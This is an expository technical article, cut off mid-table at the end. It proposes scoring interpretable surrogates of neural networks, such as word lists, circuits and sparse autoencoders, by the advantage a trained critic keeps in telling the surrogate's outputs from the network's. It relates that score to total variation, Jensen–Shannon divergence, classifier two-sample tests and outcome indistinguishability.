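# Measuring what an explanation of a neural network leaves out by what a critic can still detect

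## Explanations as stand-ins, and the question of what they miss

An interpretable surrogate is a simpler system that stands in for all or part of a neural network and serves as an explanation of it. It could be a decision tree that copies a bank's credit-scoring network, or a short list of internal components that a researcher claims are enough to carry out a task. A surrogate leaves things out because it is simpler, and one way to measure how much is to train another program, called a critic, to tell the network's behaviour from the surrogate's. How much better the critic does than guessing measures what it has detected, so a critic that can only guess has detected nothing that the explanation misses.

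The target model is the network being explained, and an explanation is complete to the degree that it accounts for everything in the behaviour under study. Completeness is hard to establish. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, puts incompleteness first among the limits of explanations that describe a network's internal mechanisms. An analysis may find a component that does help cause the behaviour, such as one that retrieves facts about Paris, without showing whether that component is sufficient or is one of several that produce the behaviour together.

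### Explanations that run

A neural network computes in layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes a new list on. The numbers an input produces along the way are called activations. A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its last layer gives a probability to every token that might come next. The model writes by picking a token, adding it to the text, and repeating the process. A classifier's last layer instead gives a score to each class.

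Developers design the training process but mostly do not know what the trained network computes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. This definition suggests that we can test an explanation that supports predictions by turning it into a program that makes them and comparing the program's output with the network's.

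*Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) replaced parts of one block of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, with English descriptions of when each internal unit fires. A larger model, Llama 3 8B, read each description and the surrounding text, then rated from zero to ten how strongly the unit should fire. Pythia then ran on those predicted values, and the increase in its next-token prediction error measured the damage. Some of the damage came from swapping the block for a sparser, more readable substitute, which raised the error to that of a Pythia version trained on a quarter of the data even before any descriptions were used.

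Most of the evidence on what surrogates miss concerns three kinds of surrogate. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a model's activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary, and the rebuilt activations then replace the originals. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for instance, each token's 768 activations pass through a dictionary of 6,144 entries, of which only eight may be active at once. A circuit is a subset of the network's components that runs with everything outside it switched off or, in the test known as causal scrubbing, with activations from other inputs replacing those the explanation marks as irrelevant. A distilled student is a separate model, such as a decision tree or a rule list, that learns to imitate the target model's outputs. Its appeal, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial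 Optimization* (2026), is that a user can reason with the student directly instead of querying the original.

### Queries, admissible surrogates and a measure of error

A dictionary, a circuit and a decision tree look very different, and comparing them takes a common frame. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) offers one. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and got back brain regions that apparently predicted social emotions, because nobody had corrected for the number of comparisons. Interpretability methods have a similar problem, the paper argues: many of them return plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. Its remedy starts by treating every explanation as a surrogate fitted to a declared task, and a task has three ingredients:

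- a distribution μ over queries, where a query is any well-defined question about the target model, including "what would the output be if this activation had the value v?";
- a class E of admissible surrogates, for example all circuits or all linear models;
- a discrepancy measure D, which says how far the surrogate's answer lies from the target model's.

The risk of a surrogate e is its average discrepancy over the queries,

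$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q)\big)\right],$$

where q(ℭ) is the target model's answer to the query q and S_e(q) is the surrogate's. The smallest risk that any member of E achieves is the residual risk. When it stays high, better fitting will not help, since the class contains no good explanation of this behaviour.

Familiar measures are special cases. For circuit faithfulness, E consists of subgraphs of the network, and D is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions. Interchange-intervention accuracy, which checks a proposed high-level algorithm by swapping activations between inputs, is one minus the risk when D counts wrong predictions. In all of these measures, the researcher specifies D in advance as a formula.

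A critic can also serve as D, which is then learned through training. The link is exact if D is the total variation distance, which the Dead Salmons paper uses in a worked example. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose a critic sees a query and one answer, and must say whether the target model or the surrogate gave that answer. The best possible critic's advantage, a score that runs from 0 for guessing to 1 for certainty, then equals L_μ(e). A trained critic will usually fall somewhat short of the best possible one.

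### A word list that ignores negation

A simple explanation of a network that labels film reviews positive or negative might be a word list: "good" counts +1, "bad" counts −1, and the sign of the sum gives the label. Unlike the network, the list does not handle negation. The numbers in the table below are invented, and each review contains just one of the four phrases. The last column shows a patched list that gives "not" a weight of −2.

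| Phrase in the review | Reviews per 1,000 | Network | Word list | Patched list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 450 | positive | positive | positive |
| bad | 450 | negative | negative | negative |
| not good | 70 | negative | positive | negative |
| not bad | 30 | positive | negative | negative |

For each review, a coin toss decides whether the critic sees the network's label or the list's, and the critic has to identify the source. On the 900 reviews without negation the two labels are the same, so the critic can only guess. On the other 100 they differ. A positive label for "not good" must come from the list, and a negative one from the network. A critic that has learned this is right about 550 times in 1,000, an advantage of 0.10.

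Only the "not bad" reviews help the critic against the patched list, and its advantage drops to 0.03. No other choice of weights does better. To get all four phrases right, "not" plus "good" would have to score below zero and "not" plus "bad" above it. That would require a higher weight for "bad" than for "good", and the list would then get plain "good" or plain "bad" wrong. Any word list must therefore fail on at least one phrase, and "not bad" is the rarest. So 0.03 is the residual risk of word lists as a class for this task, and the other 0.07 was specific to the original list.

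When each review has one definite label, counting disagreements gives the same 0.10 without a critic. Training a critic becomes useful when the outputs are long texts or samples from a distribution, because two runs of the same model seldom match and there is no obvious thing to count. A trained critic also ranks the inputs by its confidence. Someone who reads the reviews at the top of that ranking will find many negations and know what to add to the explanation.

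### Other things that go by the name of completeness

"Completeness" has several meanings in the literature. The closest to the one used here is in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), which treats fidelity as a measure of completeness with respect to the black box. Fidelity is the agreement between the surrogate and the target model on a chosen score.

Yeh, Kim and colleagues, in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), score a set of concepts, which they represent as directions in a network's activations. They keep only how strongly each concept is present, train a small network to map those values back into the activations, let the rest of the target model finish the computation, and compute

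$$\eta = \frac{\text{accuracy from the concepts alone} - \text{accuracy of random guessing}}{\text{accuracy of the target model} - \text{accuracy of random guessing}}.$$

Their own illustration has the same structure as the negation case. If the output is the exclusive-or of several independent coin flips, knowing all but one of them leaves accuracy at chance, and η is 0. But both accuracies in the formula are measured against the true labels, so η can miss differences that a critic would detect. Suppose that, in a two-class task, the target model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly, and predictions from the concepts are also correct on 90 but wrong on a different ten. Then η is 1, a perfect score, but the two systems disagree on 20 images, and a critic that sees the image and the prediction can reach an advantage of 0.20.

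Whether that disagreement matters depends on the purpose. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, argues that people who want to replace a network with something readable should care about accuracy, while people who want to understand the network they have should care about fidelity. For the second group, a surrogate that generalises better than the network is a problem, because it may hide the network's limitations. The critic serves this second purpose, since it compares the surrogate with the target model rather than with the right answer.

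Feature attribution assigns each part of an input a share of the network's output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) requires these shares to satisfy completeness, which means they must add up to the difference between the output for the actual input and the output for a neutral baseline, such as a black image. Suppose the network gives "not good" a probability of 0.1 of being positive and gives an empty text 0.5. Shares of −0.6 for "not" and +0.2 for "good" satisfy completeness, and so do shares of −0.2 for each word. Completeness fixes only the sum of the shares for one input and does not determine what the network would do with another.

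Completeness is also different from correctness. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, warns that comparing outputs does not guarantee that an explanation follows the network's own reasoning. The Dead Salmons paper gives an example in which a toy network copies its input, 0 or 1, into two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node holds a 1. A circuit with only A reproduces every output, and so does a circuit with only B. A critic that sees only inputs and outputs therefore has an advantage of zero against either circuit, although each omits one of the two nodes. An intervention can expose the omission. If B is forced to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1 but the A-only circuit outputs 0. Whether an explanation is complete therefore depends on the queries chosen to test it.

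An explanation can be complete without being readable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that any circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself. By the same logic, no critic could distinguish a full copy of the target model from the original, but nobody would learn anything from the copy. A critic's score therefore means little unless the researcher also states which surrogates were allowed. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) attributes reported gains in the faithfulness of concept methods partly to overly complex surrogates. It proposes a sanity check that earlier surrogates fail, which is that an explanation built from random concepts should score worse. How well people understand a surrogate is a separate question for user studies, and the Dead Salmons paper explicitly leaves it out of scope.

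### How established the idea is

The critic score is a proposal. As of December 2026, no benchmark appears to use it, and no published paper appears to score an interpretability surrogate by the advantage a trained critic still has against it. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a catalogue of metrics for explainable AI, lists 34 works that compare a surrogate's outputs with those of the black box. The measures it names for this are fixed formulas such as accuracy, squared error, correlation and Kullback–Leibler divergence. The closest work on circuits is *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), which uses formal statistical tests but also defines faithfulness as the average of a chosen similarity score over a task's examples.

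Some work on explanations also uses adversaries, but for a different purpose. Liang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Infidelity Learning for Model Interpretation*, train an explainer to select the important words of a text. One network learns to predict the target model's output from the selected words, an adversary learns to predict it from the remaining words, and the explainer learns to leave as little useful information as possible for the adversary. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) uses a similar adversary to prevent a form of cheating in which the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one are selected. The word's position reveals the label, so the label can be predicted perfectly from a word that explains nothing. In both papers the adversary examines the words that were not selected. If the selection from "not a good film" is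 "good", it would find the "not". The adversary shapes the explainer during training and does not compare the behaviour of two systems. Liang and colleagues base their final evaluation on how well the selected features predict the output, and on human judgement.

Bewley gets closer, for agents that act step by step in an environment. One of Bewley's candidate measures is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another gap between distributions, applied to the situations and actions that the readable agent and the original each produce. Generative adversarial imitation learning minimises this divergence using a critic. As *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) describes it, a discriminator learns to distinguish the agent's steps from an expert's, and the agent earns reward for steps that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. Bewley reports no experiment with the measure,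 and cautions that when agents are restricted to a readable class, improving on the measure need not steadily improve fidelity or task performance.

In neuroscience, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose a similar test in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*. A model of a brain should pass when it differs from real brains no more than one brain differs from another. They use no trained critic, and instead apply a standard two-sample test to distances that the researcher chooses. (*Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (2025) also has a "Turing test for interpretability", but it concerns whether a user's inferences match the system's.) The brain-to-brain comparison corresponds to the noise floor a critic needs, which is the advantage it gets when it compares the target model with itself or with an equivalent copy. On common benchmarks for the macaque visual cortex, models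 already reach about 90% of the agreement found between animals. Feather and colleagues conclude from this that the field needs harder benchmarks, not that the visual cortex is nearly explained.

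## What the critic's score means

In the film-review example, counting disagreements was enough to find the critic's advantage. The general case requires two probability distributions. The first, P, is the distribution of pairs (x, y), where x is an input drawn from the chosen distribution of queries and y is the target model's answer. The second, Q, is the distribution of these pairs when the surrogate answers instead. Both use the same distribution of inputs, so P and Q can differ only in how the answer depends on the input.

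Here y is the answer a user receives, such as a label, a sampled token or a sampled text. If y were instead the full list of output probabilities to every decimal place, a critic could always tell the network from a surrogate whose probabilities were all off by a millionth.

### The best possible critic

A critic that has to name the source of each pair in effect picks a set A of pairs for which it answers "target model". Its true-positive rate is P(A), its false-positive rate is Q(A), and its advantage is P(A) − Q(A). If a fair coin chooses the source, the critic's accuracy is

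$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac12 P(A) + \tfrac12\big(1 - Q(A)\big) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\big(P(A) - Q(A)\big).$$

If one system supplies more examples than the other, balanced accuracy replaces accuracy as the critic's score. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes.

The best A contains exactly the pairs that the target model produces with higher probability than the surrogate does. Adding a pair that the surrogate favours would lower P(A) − Q(A), and so would removing one that the target model favours. With this choice of A, the advantage is the total variation distance,

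$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \max_A |P(A) - Q(A)| = \tfrac12 \sum_{x,y} |p(x,y) - q(x,y)|,$$

and the best critic's accuracy is 1/2 + TV(P,Q)/2. Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance*, derive the same identity for the classifier's error, 1/2 − TV/2, and use it to check how closely synthetic data resemble real data.

*High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (Michel and Näf, 2020) mentions an equivalent definition that is easier to interpret. The total variation distance is the fraction of probability mass that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the best critic has an advantage of 0.06, changing 6% of the surrogate's answers could make it indistinguishable from the target model, but changing fewer could not.

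When a trained critic picks a worse set, its advantage falls short of the distance by twice its excess error, as Tao and colleagues show. Suppose a critic of the original word list has learned what happens with "not good" but not with "not bad". Its advantage is 0.07, while the true distance is 0.10. The trained critic's advantage is therefore a lower bound on what the explanation leaves out. Either a perfect surrogate or a weak critic would produce an advantage of zero, so the advantage needs to be reported with a description of the critic and its noise floor.

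### Using the critic's confidence

Most classifiers produce a probability rather than a bare verdict. Let c(x, y) be the probability the critic gives to "target model". Training usually minimises the cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily:

$$H(c) = -\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_P[\log c] - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_Q[\log(1-c)].$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a critic that always answers one half scores log 2, or about 0.693. The lowest cross-entropy belongs to the critic c* = p/(p+q), which gives each pair the actual odds that it came from the target model. Write M for the even mixture of P and Q, with density m. Then c* = p/(2m), so −log c* equals log 2 − log(p/m), and the average of log(p/m) under P is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to M. The same steps work for Q, and together they give

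$$H(c^*) = \log 2 - \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) - \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M) = \log 2 - \mathrm{JS}(P,Q),$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The identity appears in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), the paper that introduced the training of a generator against a discriminator. There it takes the form −log 4 + 2·JS, because the paper's objective is −2 times the cross-entropy used here. The divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to log 2 for distributions that never overlap, a range that *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) also gives.

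If a trained critic has a cross-entropy of 0.65 nats on held-out data, it has detected 0.693 − 0.65, or about 0.043 nats of divergence, which is 6% of the maximum. Apart from sampling error, this is again a lower bound. An overconfident critic can score worse than 0.693 even if it is right more than half the time. Its cross-entropy then gives no information about the surrogate, and accuracy is the better measure.

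The divergence distinguishes a few obvious errors from many slight ones, which the advantage does not. Against the original word list, the best critic can identify the source of about a tenth of the pairs with certainty and can only guess on the rest. Its advantage is 0.10, and the divergence is a tenth of log 2, or 0.069 nats. If instead a network called every review positive with probability 0.55 and its surrogate did so with probability 0.45, the best critic's advantage would again be 0.10, but the divergence would be only 0.005 nats, because each answer is weak evidence of its source. These two cases are the extremes. For a given advantage, the divergence is highest when the errors are few and obvious, and lowest when they are slight and spread over all the inputs. Since the divergence is at most log 2 (0.693) times the advantage, a divergence of 0.043 nats implies a total variation distance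 of at least 0.043/0.693, or 0.06.

### The classifier two-sample test

With finite data, a critic will sometimes beat chance by luck. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, analyse a standard way to deal with this, which they trace back to work by Jerome Friedman in 2003. Applied to a surrogate, it goes like this:

1. Collect equally many pairs from the target model and from the surrogate, and pool them.
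2. Label each pair with its source.
3. Shuffle the pool and split it into a training part and a held-out part.
4. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the label.
5. Measure its accuracy on the held-out part and compare it with what chance would produce.

If P and Q are identical, the critic has a 1/2 chance of being right on each held-out example. Its accuracy over n held-out examples is then roughly normal with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). For n = 10,000 the standard error is 0.005, so an accuracy of 53% is six standard errors above chance, which would almost never happen by luck. The critic's estimated advantage is then 2 × 0.53 − 1 = 0.06. This calculation assumes that the examples are independent, which can be arranged by tossing a coin for each input to decide which of the two systems answers it. If both systems answer every input, the two answers should go together into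 either the training set or the held-out set, and the standard error must account for the pairing.

A test can also miss a real difference. For a critic whose true accuracy is 1/2 + ε, Lopez-Paz and Oquab approximate the probability of detection by

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{n} - z/2}{\sqrt{1/4 - \varepsilon^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is 1.645 if one accepts a 5% rate of false alarms. A critic that is truly right 53% of the time would pass this test in about 60% of attempts with 1,000 held-out examples, and nearly always with 10,000. At a true accuracy of 50.5%, even 10,000 examples detect the difference only about a quarter of the time. Held-out examples compete with training examples for the same data, and a flexible classifier, which can find subtler differences, needs more of the latter.

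Lopez-Paz and Oquab found that a network with one hidden layer of 20 units was enough for some realistic problems. It detected a difference between samples of papers from two categories of the NIPS machine-learning conference in every trial, for all five pairs of categories, with between 138 and 394 held-out examples. When both samples came from the same category, it wrongly detected a difference in 0.2% of trials.

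Classification tests for a difference indirectly and loses some power. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, worked out the loss for two normal distributions with different means. The classifier's power grows with the amount of data at the best possible rate, but with a worse constant. When the difference is small, their formulas imply that the classifier needs about two and a half times as many samples as the best direct test. That seems acceptable for texts, where nobody knows which direct test to use.

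A bigger problem is that the test only checks whether the surrogate and its target model differ at all, which is of little interest here. The surrogate is simpler, so the two almost certainly differ somewhere, and a good classifier will detect this with enough data. Michel and Näf therefore recommend reporting a lower bound on the size of the difference. They add the critic's held-out accuracies on the two classes, then subtract one and a margin for sampling error. With 5,000 held-out examples from each system and 53% accuracy on both, the margin at 95% confidence is 0.016, so the total variation distance is at least 0.044 with that confidence. This bound is valid whatever critic produced the verdicts.

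Michel and Näf also found that the usual cutoff, which assigns a pair to whichever source the critic considers likelier, can hide a rare difference. In their example, one distribution is a standard normal in twelve dimensions, and the other is the same except that 1% of its points come from a shifted cluster. The true distance between them is just under 0.01. With a cutoff of 0.5, a random forest did no better than chance on 10,000 points from each. With a cutoff of 0.7, it flagged 75 points from the contaminated sample and 13 from the clean one, a difference that chance would produce about once in a thousand tries. The usual cutoff could similarly hide the errors of a surrogate that is wrong on only 1% of inputs. Trying many cutoffs and keeping the best makes a chance difference more likely to look real, so Michel and Näf give a version of their bound that corrects for this choice.

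All of this relies on both systems receiving inputs from the same distribution. If a researcher has only the network's answers to last year's queries and the surrogate's answers to this year's, a critic could succeed by recognising the year. Lee, Cha and Kim (2026), in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, prove that correcting for such a mismatch is impossible without further assumptions. When the inputs are continuous and their distributions may differ, any test that keeps its false alarms below a given rate also detects real differences no more often than that rate. A researcher who can run both systems can avoid the problem by drawing new inputs for both from the same source.

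### What the advantage implies for other metrics

Researchers usually compare a surrogate with its target model on particular scores, such as accuracy or the share of requests refused. Let s(x, y) be any score between 0 and 1 for a single answer. Its average under P can differ from its average under Q by at most the best critic's advantage:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_P[s] - \mathbb{E}_Q[s]\big| \le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

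To prove this, turn the score into a critic. Pick a threshold t at random between 0 and 1, and answer "target model" if s(x, y) is above t. For any fixed t this is an ordinary critic, so its advantage is at most TV(P,Q), and averaging over thresholds cannot raise it above that. But the average advantage is exactly the gap between the two mean scores, because

$$\mathbb{E}_P[s] - \mathbb{E}_Q[s] = \int_0^1 \big(P(s>t) - Q(s>t)\big)\,dt.$$

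If the gap is negative, swapping the critic's two answers gives the same bound.

If the total variation distance is 0.06, the surrogate's accuracy, refusal rate and share of answers that mention Paris are each within six percentage points of the target model's on this distribution of inputs. If answers are scored from 0 to 10, the two models' average scores differ by at most 0.6 points.

This guarantee requires the best possible critic, so a trained critic's advantage of 0.06 does not provide it. The inequality can still be used to test the trained critic, because any metric can serve as a critic. If the two systems' refusal rates differ by eight percentage points while the trained critic's advantage is 0.06, and sampling error cannot explain the gap, the trained critic has missed something. Checking a few familiar metrics this way takes little effort and can reveal an undertrained critic.

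The bound does not cover measures without an upper limit. For example, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target model to the surrogate is infinite if the surrogate assigns zero probability to a token that the target model produces once in a million times, even though the total variation distance for that input could be only one in a million.

The converse of the inequality fails, because averages can be equal even when the differences are large. For example, the two image classifiers described earlier are equally accurate but wrong on different images. Accuracy corresponds to a critic that checks only whether an answer is right, and that critic has an advantage of zero on this pair. The only score certain to show the whole difference is the best critic's verdict.

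A middle course between using one metric and using all possible metrics is to list the metrics that matter and build a critic from each. Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, do this for loss functions, which assign a penalty to acting on a prediction once the outcome is known. For each pairing of a loss with a rival prediction rule, they construct a critic that computes how much worse the rival does than the predictor under that loss. A predictor that passes every critic's test is guaranteed to do about as well as the best rival under every loss on the list. These critics compare predictions with real outcomes rather than explanations with networks, but the construction shows how to turn a list of metrics into a class of critics.

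### Outcome indistinguishability

The theory that Gopalan and colleagues build on starts from a puzzle about forecasts. A program may give a patient a 70% chance of surviving for five years, but the patient will either survive or not, and nobody ever observes the 70%. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, propose to judge such a program by whether its simulated outcomes look like real ones. Nature assigns each individual i an outcome o*, which is 0 or 1. The predictor assigns a probability p̃(i), and a biased coin with that probability produces a simulated outcome õ. The predictor satisfies outcome indistinguishability for a class 𝒜 of distinguishers, with tolerance ε, if every A in 𝒜 obeys

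$$\Big|\Pr\big[A(i, o^*; \tilde p) = 1\big] - \Pr\big[A(i, \tilde o; \tilde p) = 1\big]\Big| \le \varepsilon.$$

A distinguisher is a critic in the terms used here, and the left-hand side is its advantage. The definition has four levels, depending on how much access to the predictor the distinguisher gets. Dwork and colleagues illustrate them with a medical board that audits the survival program:

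| Level | What the board sees |
|---|---|
| No access | patients' files, each with a real or simulated outcome |
| Sample access | also the program's prediction for each of those patients |
| Oracle access | also its predictions for any other patients the board asks about |
| Code access | also the program's code |

Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022), in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability*, replace Nature with a "target predictor". This setup is close to that of a surrogate and its network. They show that the highest advantage of any distinguisher in the class is at most the average absolute difference between the two predictors' probabilities, and equals it if the class contains every possible distinguisher. For outcomes of 0 or 1, that average is the total variation distance between P and Q.

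Researchers can restrict the class of critics deliberately. Hu and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has to detect obstructions, where missing a parked vehicle matters far more than missing some leaves. A predictor with an average error of 0.2 may be preferable to one with an average error of 0.1 if well-chosen distinguishers have an advantage of only 0.01 against the first. A researcher who wants to explain how a network handles negation could likewise use a class of critics restricted to negation, and the score would then describe only that behaviour.

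A wrong model can also pass the test when the class of critics is restricted. Dwork and colleagues imagine a population in which half of the individuals have a probability of 1 and the rest have a probability of 0, and no efficient program can tell the two groups apart. A predictor that gives everyone a probability of 0.5 then passes the test of every efficient distinguisher, although it is off by 0.5 for each individual. Similarly, a surrogate that tossed a coin could pass the critics' test if the network's output depended on a cryptographic function of its input.

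This is an instance of a general theorem about programs whose size is the number of gates in a circuit that computes them. For distinguishers of size s with no access or sample access, some predictor of size proportional to s/ε² passes, however complicated Nature is. The proof starts with any predictor and, as long as some distinguisher beats it, shifts the predictions in the direction that distinguisher reveals. Each correction brings the predictor closer to Nature by at least a minimum amount, so the process has to stop. The resulting predictor is a stack of corrections and may not be readable, so the theorem does not guarantee that a decision tree or a word list can pass.

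Dwork and Tankala (2025) strengthen the result for the no-access case in *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*. They show that every function with yes-or-no outputs has a "supersimulator", which fools even distinguishers much larger than itself. The required size depends on the function and can be enormous. In an example from an earlier version, *Supersimulators* (2025), the upper limit on this size for inputs of n bits is n to the power of 10³⁰⁰. A surrogate that fools a critic far larger than itself may therefore still be inaccurate.

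When distinguishers have oracle access, meaning they can query the predictor, a predictor that passes their tests may need to be far larger than they are. Dwork and colleagues show this, under standard assumptions about how hard clique counting is, by constructing cases in which the correct answers come in levels of increasing difficulty. Their example is counting ever larger cliques (groups of nodes in a network that are all connected to each other). A distinguisher can check an answer at one level by querying the predictor several times at the level below, without doing the hard computation itself. To pass these consistency checks, the predictor has to be correct at even the hardest level. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors of risk-prediction software should be able to query it and not only receive records of past predictions.

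### Replacing Nature with a network

The definition still works word for word when a target model replaces Nature and a surrogate replaces the predictor. The existence theorem still holds too, since it assumes nothing about Nature, and the access levels also carry over. An interpretable surrogate is meant to be read, so it would be odd to withhold its code from the critic, and the more demanding levels seem the natural ones for testing an explanation.

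A researcher can run a network on any input as often as needed, whereas each patient has only one outcome. For a classifier that always gives the same label to the same input, the critic's task then reduces to counting disagreements, as with the film reviews.

For a language model's next token, the researcher can usually read off both systems' probabilities, so here too a formula gives the distance. The distance for one input is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, and the overall distance is the average over inputs. For long texts the sum has too many terms to compute, so the researcher has to use the trained critic. The formula can't be used with Nature, because nobody can observe its probabilities. Dwork and colleagues also consider distinguishers that do have access to Nature's probabilities, and find that even very simple ones force the predictor to be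 statistically close to Nature.

Repeated questions also give the critic more evidence. If the best critic's advantage with one answer is d, its advantage with k independent answers is at most 1 − (1 − d)^k. An advantage of 0.06 with one answer could grow to as much as 0.46 with ten. Advantages reported in two studies are therefore comparable only if the critics saw the same number of answers at a time.

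Finally, a critic of a network can choose its own queries. It can search for inputs that distinguish the two systems, or set an internal activation to a chosen value, as in the two-node example. Each choice changes the distribution of queries, and therefore P, Q and the distance between them.

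## How strong the critic should be and what it should see

The best possible critic's advantage equals the total variation distance, but a researcher can only report the advantage of a particular critic. That advantage depends on the critic's size, how many examples it learned from and what information it receives about each answer, so it can change even when the target model and the surrogate stay the same.

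In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how much the critic's design matters. They had four open language models continue passages from the web, and trained classifiers to identify which model had written each continuation. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. A classifier built on BERT, a text model from 2018, was right 66.0% of the time, one built on GPT-2 80.2%, and one built on the newer LLM2vec 87.3%. The differences between the models' texts were the same each time, so a researcher who had tried only BERT would have badly underestimated them.

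### What a weak critic misses

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, give a name to what a limited critic measures. Let F be the set of all neural networks with a given architecture and p adjustable weights, each producing a number between 0 and 1. The neural net distance is

$$d_F(P,Q) = \max_{D \in F} \big|\mathbb{E}_P[D] - \mathbb{E}_Q[D]\big|.$$

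If F contained every function with values between 0 and 1, this would be the total variation distance. A smaller F cannot give a larger value.

Even a very small F can work in principle. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) proves that when F consists of networks with a single neuron, the distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical. But the distance may be tiny even for distributions that differ greatly, which makes it hard to tell from sampling error.

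Arora and colleagues show that a critic of limited size can miss a large difference between two distributions. They compare a distribution with a second one that picks at random from m fixed samples of the first. Their Corollary 3.2 states that if the critics in F are networks with p weights and m is at least about p/ε², ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, then with high probability no critic in F has an advantage above ε. This holds because each critic's average over the m samples is close to its true average. A network with p weights can take only a limited number of effectively different forms, so with enough samples the averages for all of them are accurate at once.

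Suppose a language model writes stories from one fixed prompt and hardly ever repeats itself, and the surrogate picks at random from a stored list of those stories. A critic with access to the list would have an advantage close to 1, because any story not on the list must come from the model. But if the critic has only 1,000 weights, a list of about 100,000 stories, ignoring constant factors, would keep its advantage at or below 0.1. More training stories would not help this critic, because it has too few weights to memorise the list. With a tolerance of 0.1, the surrogate would pass even though it leaves out nearly everything the model could write.

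In *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, Arora and Zhang (2017) looked for this failure in image generators that had learned to produce faces a discriminator accepts as real. They estimated the number of distinct faces with the birthday paradox. If a generator can produce N equally likely images, a batch of about √N will probably contain a duplicate. Software picked out the 20 most similar pairs in each batch, and a person checked them for duplicates. For a standard generator, batches of about 400 faces contained a duplicate at least half the time. That suggests the generator can produce at most about 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than the 200,000 in the training set.

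Arora and Zhang then trained generators against discriminators of eight sizes. Diversity grew almost linearly with the discriminator's size and then levelled off. They call this a crude first test, since they varied only the width of one architecture, but the result agrees with the theory. The duplicates also suggest that giving a critic several answers at a time could strengthen it without enlarging it, because a critic that evaluates each answer separately cannot detect repetition across a surrogate's answers.

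A critic can also be weak because its training went badly. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues, 2024) gives examples in which a classifier scores 50% on two visibly different distributions because it had too few samples or an unsuitable network. Increasing the critic's size and training data until the score stops rising is a sensible precaution, but it does not prove that the critic has found everything. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, accuracy levelled off at about 10,000 training texts per model, yet their BERT classifier found much less than their LLM2vec classifier when both had that many texts.

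### When a strong critic always wins

When both systems are deterministic, the best critic's advantage is the share of inputs on which they disagree, as with the film reviews. This is a sensible measure for labels but not for real numbers. If a spam filter and its surrogate give every email scores that differ only in the sixth decimal place, the best critic's advantage is 1, the same as against a surrogate that returns random numbers.

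A critic that had to learn the filter's scores from examples would probably never match them to six decimal places. But an interpretable surrogate is easy to run, so even a simple critic with access to its code could tell the surrogate from the filter every time by computing the surrogate's score and checking for an exact match.

Text has a similar problem because small differences add up. Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

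$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}.$$

A divergence of 0.02 nats for one token therefore limits the advantage to √0.01, or 0.1. The divergence of a whole text is the sum of its tokens' divergences, averaged over texts that the target model writes. At 0.02 nats per token, a 100-token text has a divergence of 2 nats, which gives a limit of √1, or 1. The advantage can never exceed 1, so the inequality gives no information at that length.

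A high limit does not prove that the advantage is high, but the advantage can be high. Suppose two systems write only "yes" and "no", choosing each word independently. The first picks "yes" with probability 0.55 and the second with probability 0.45, so they differ by almost exactly 0.02 nats per word. The best critic guesses the first system if most of the words are "yes".

| Words seen | Divergence (nats) | Limit from Pinsker's inequality | Best critic's advantage |
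|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
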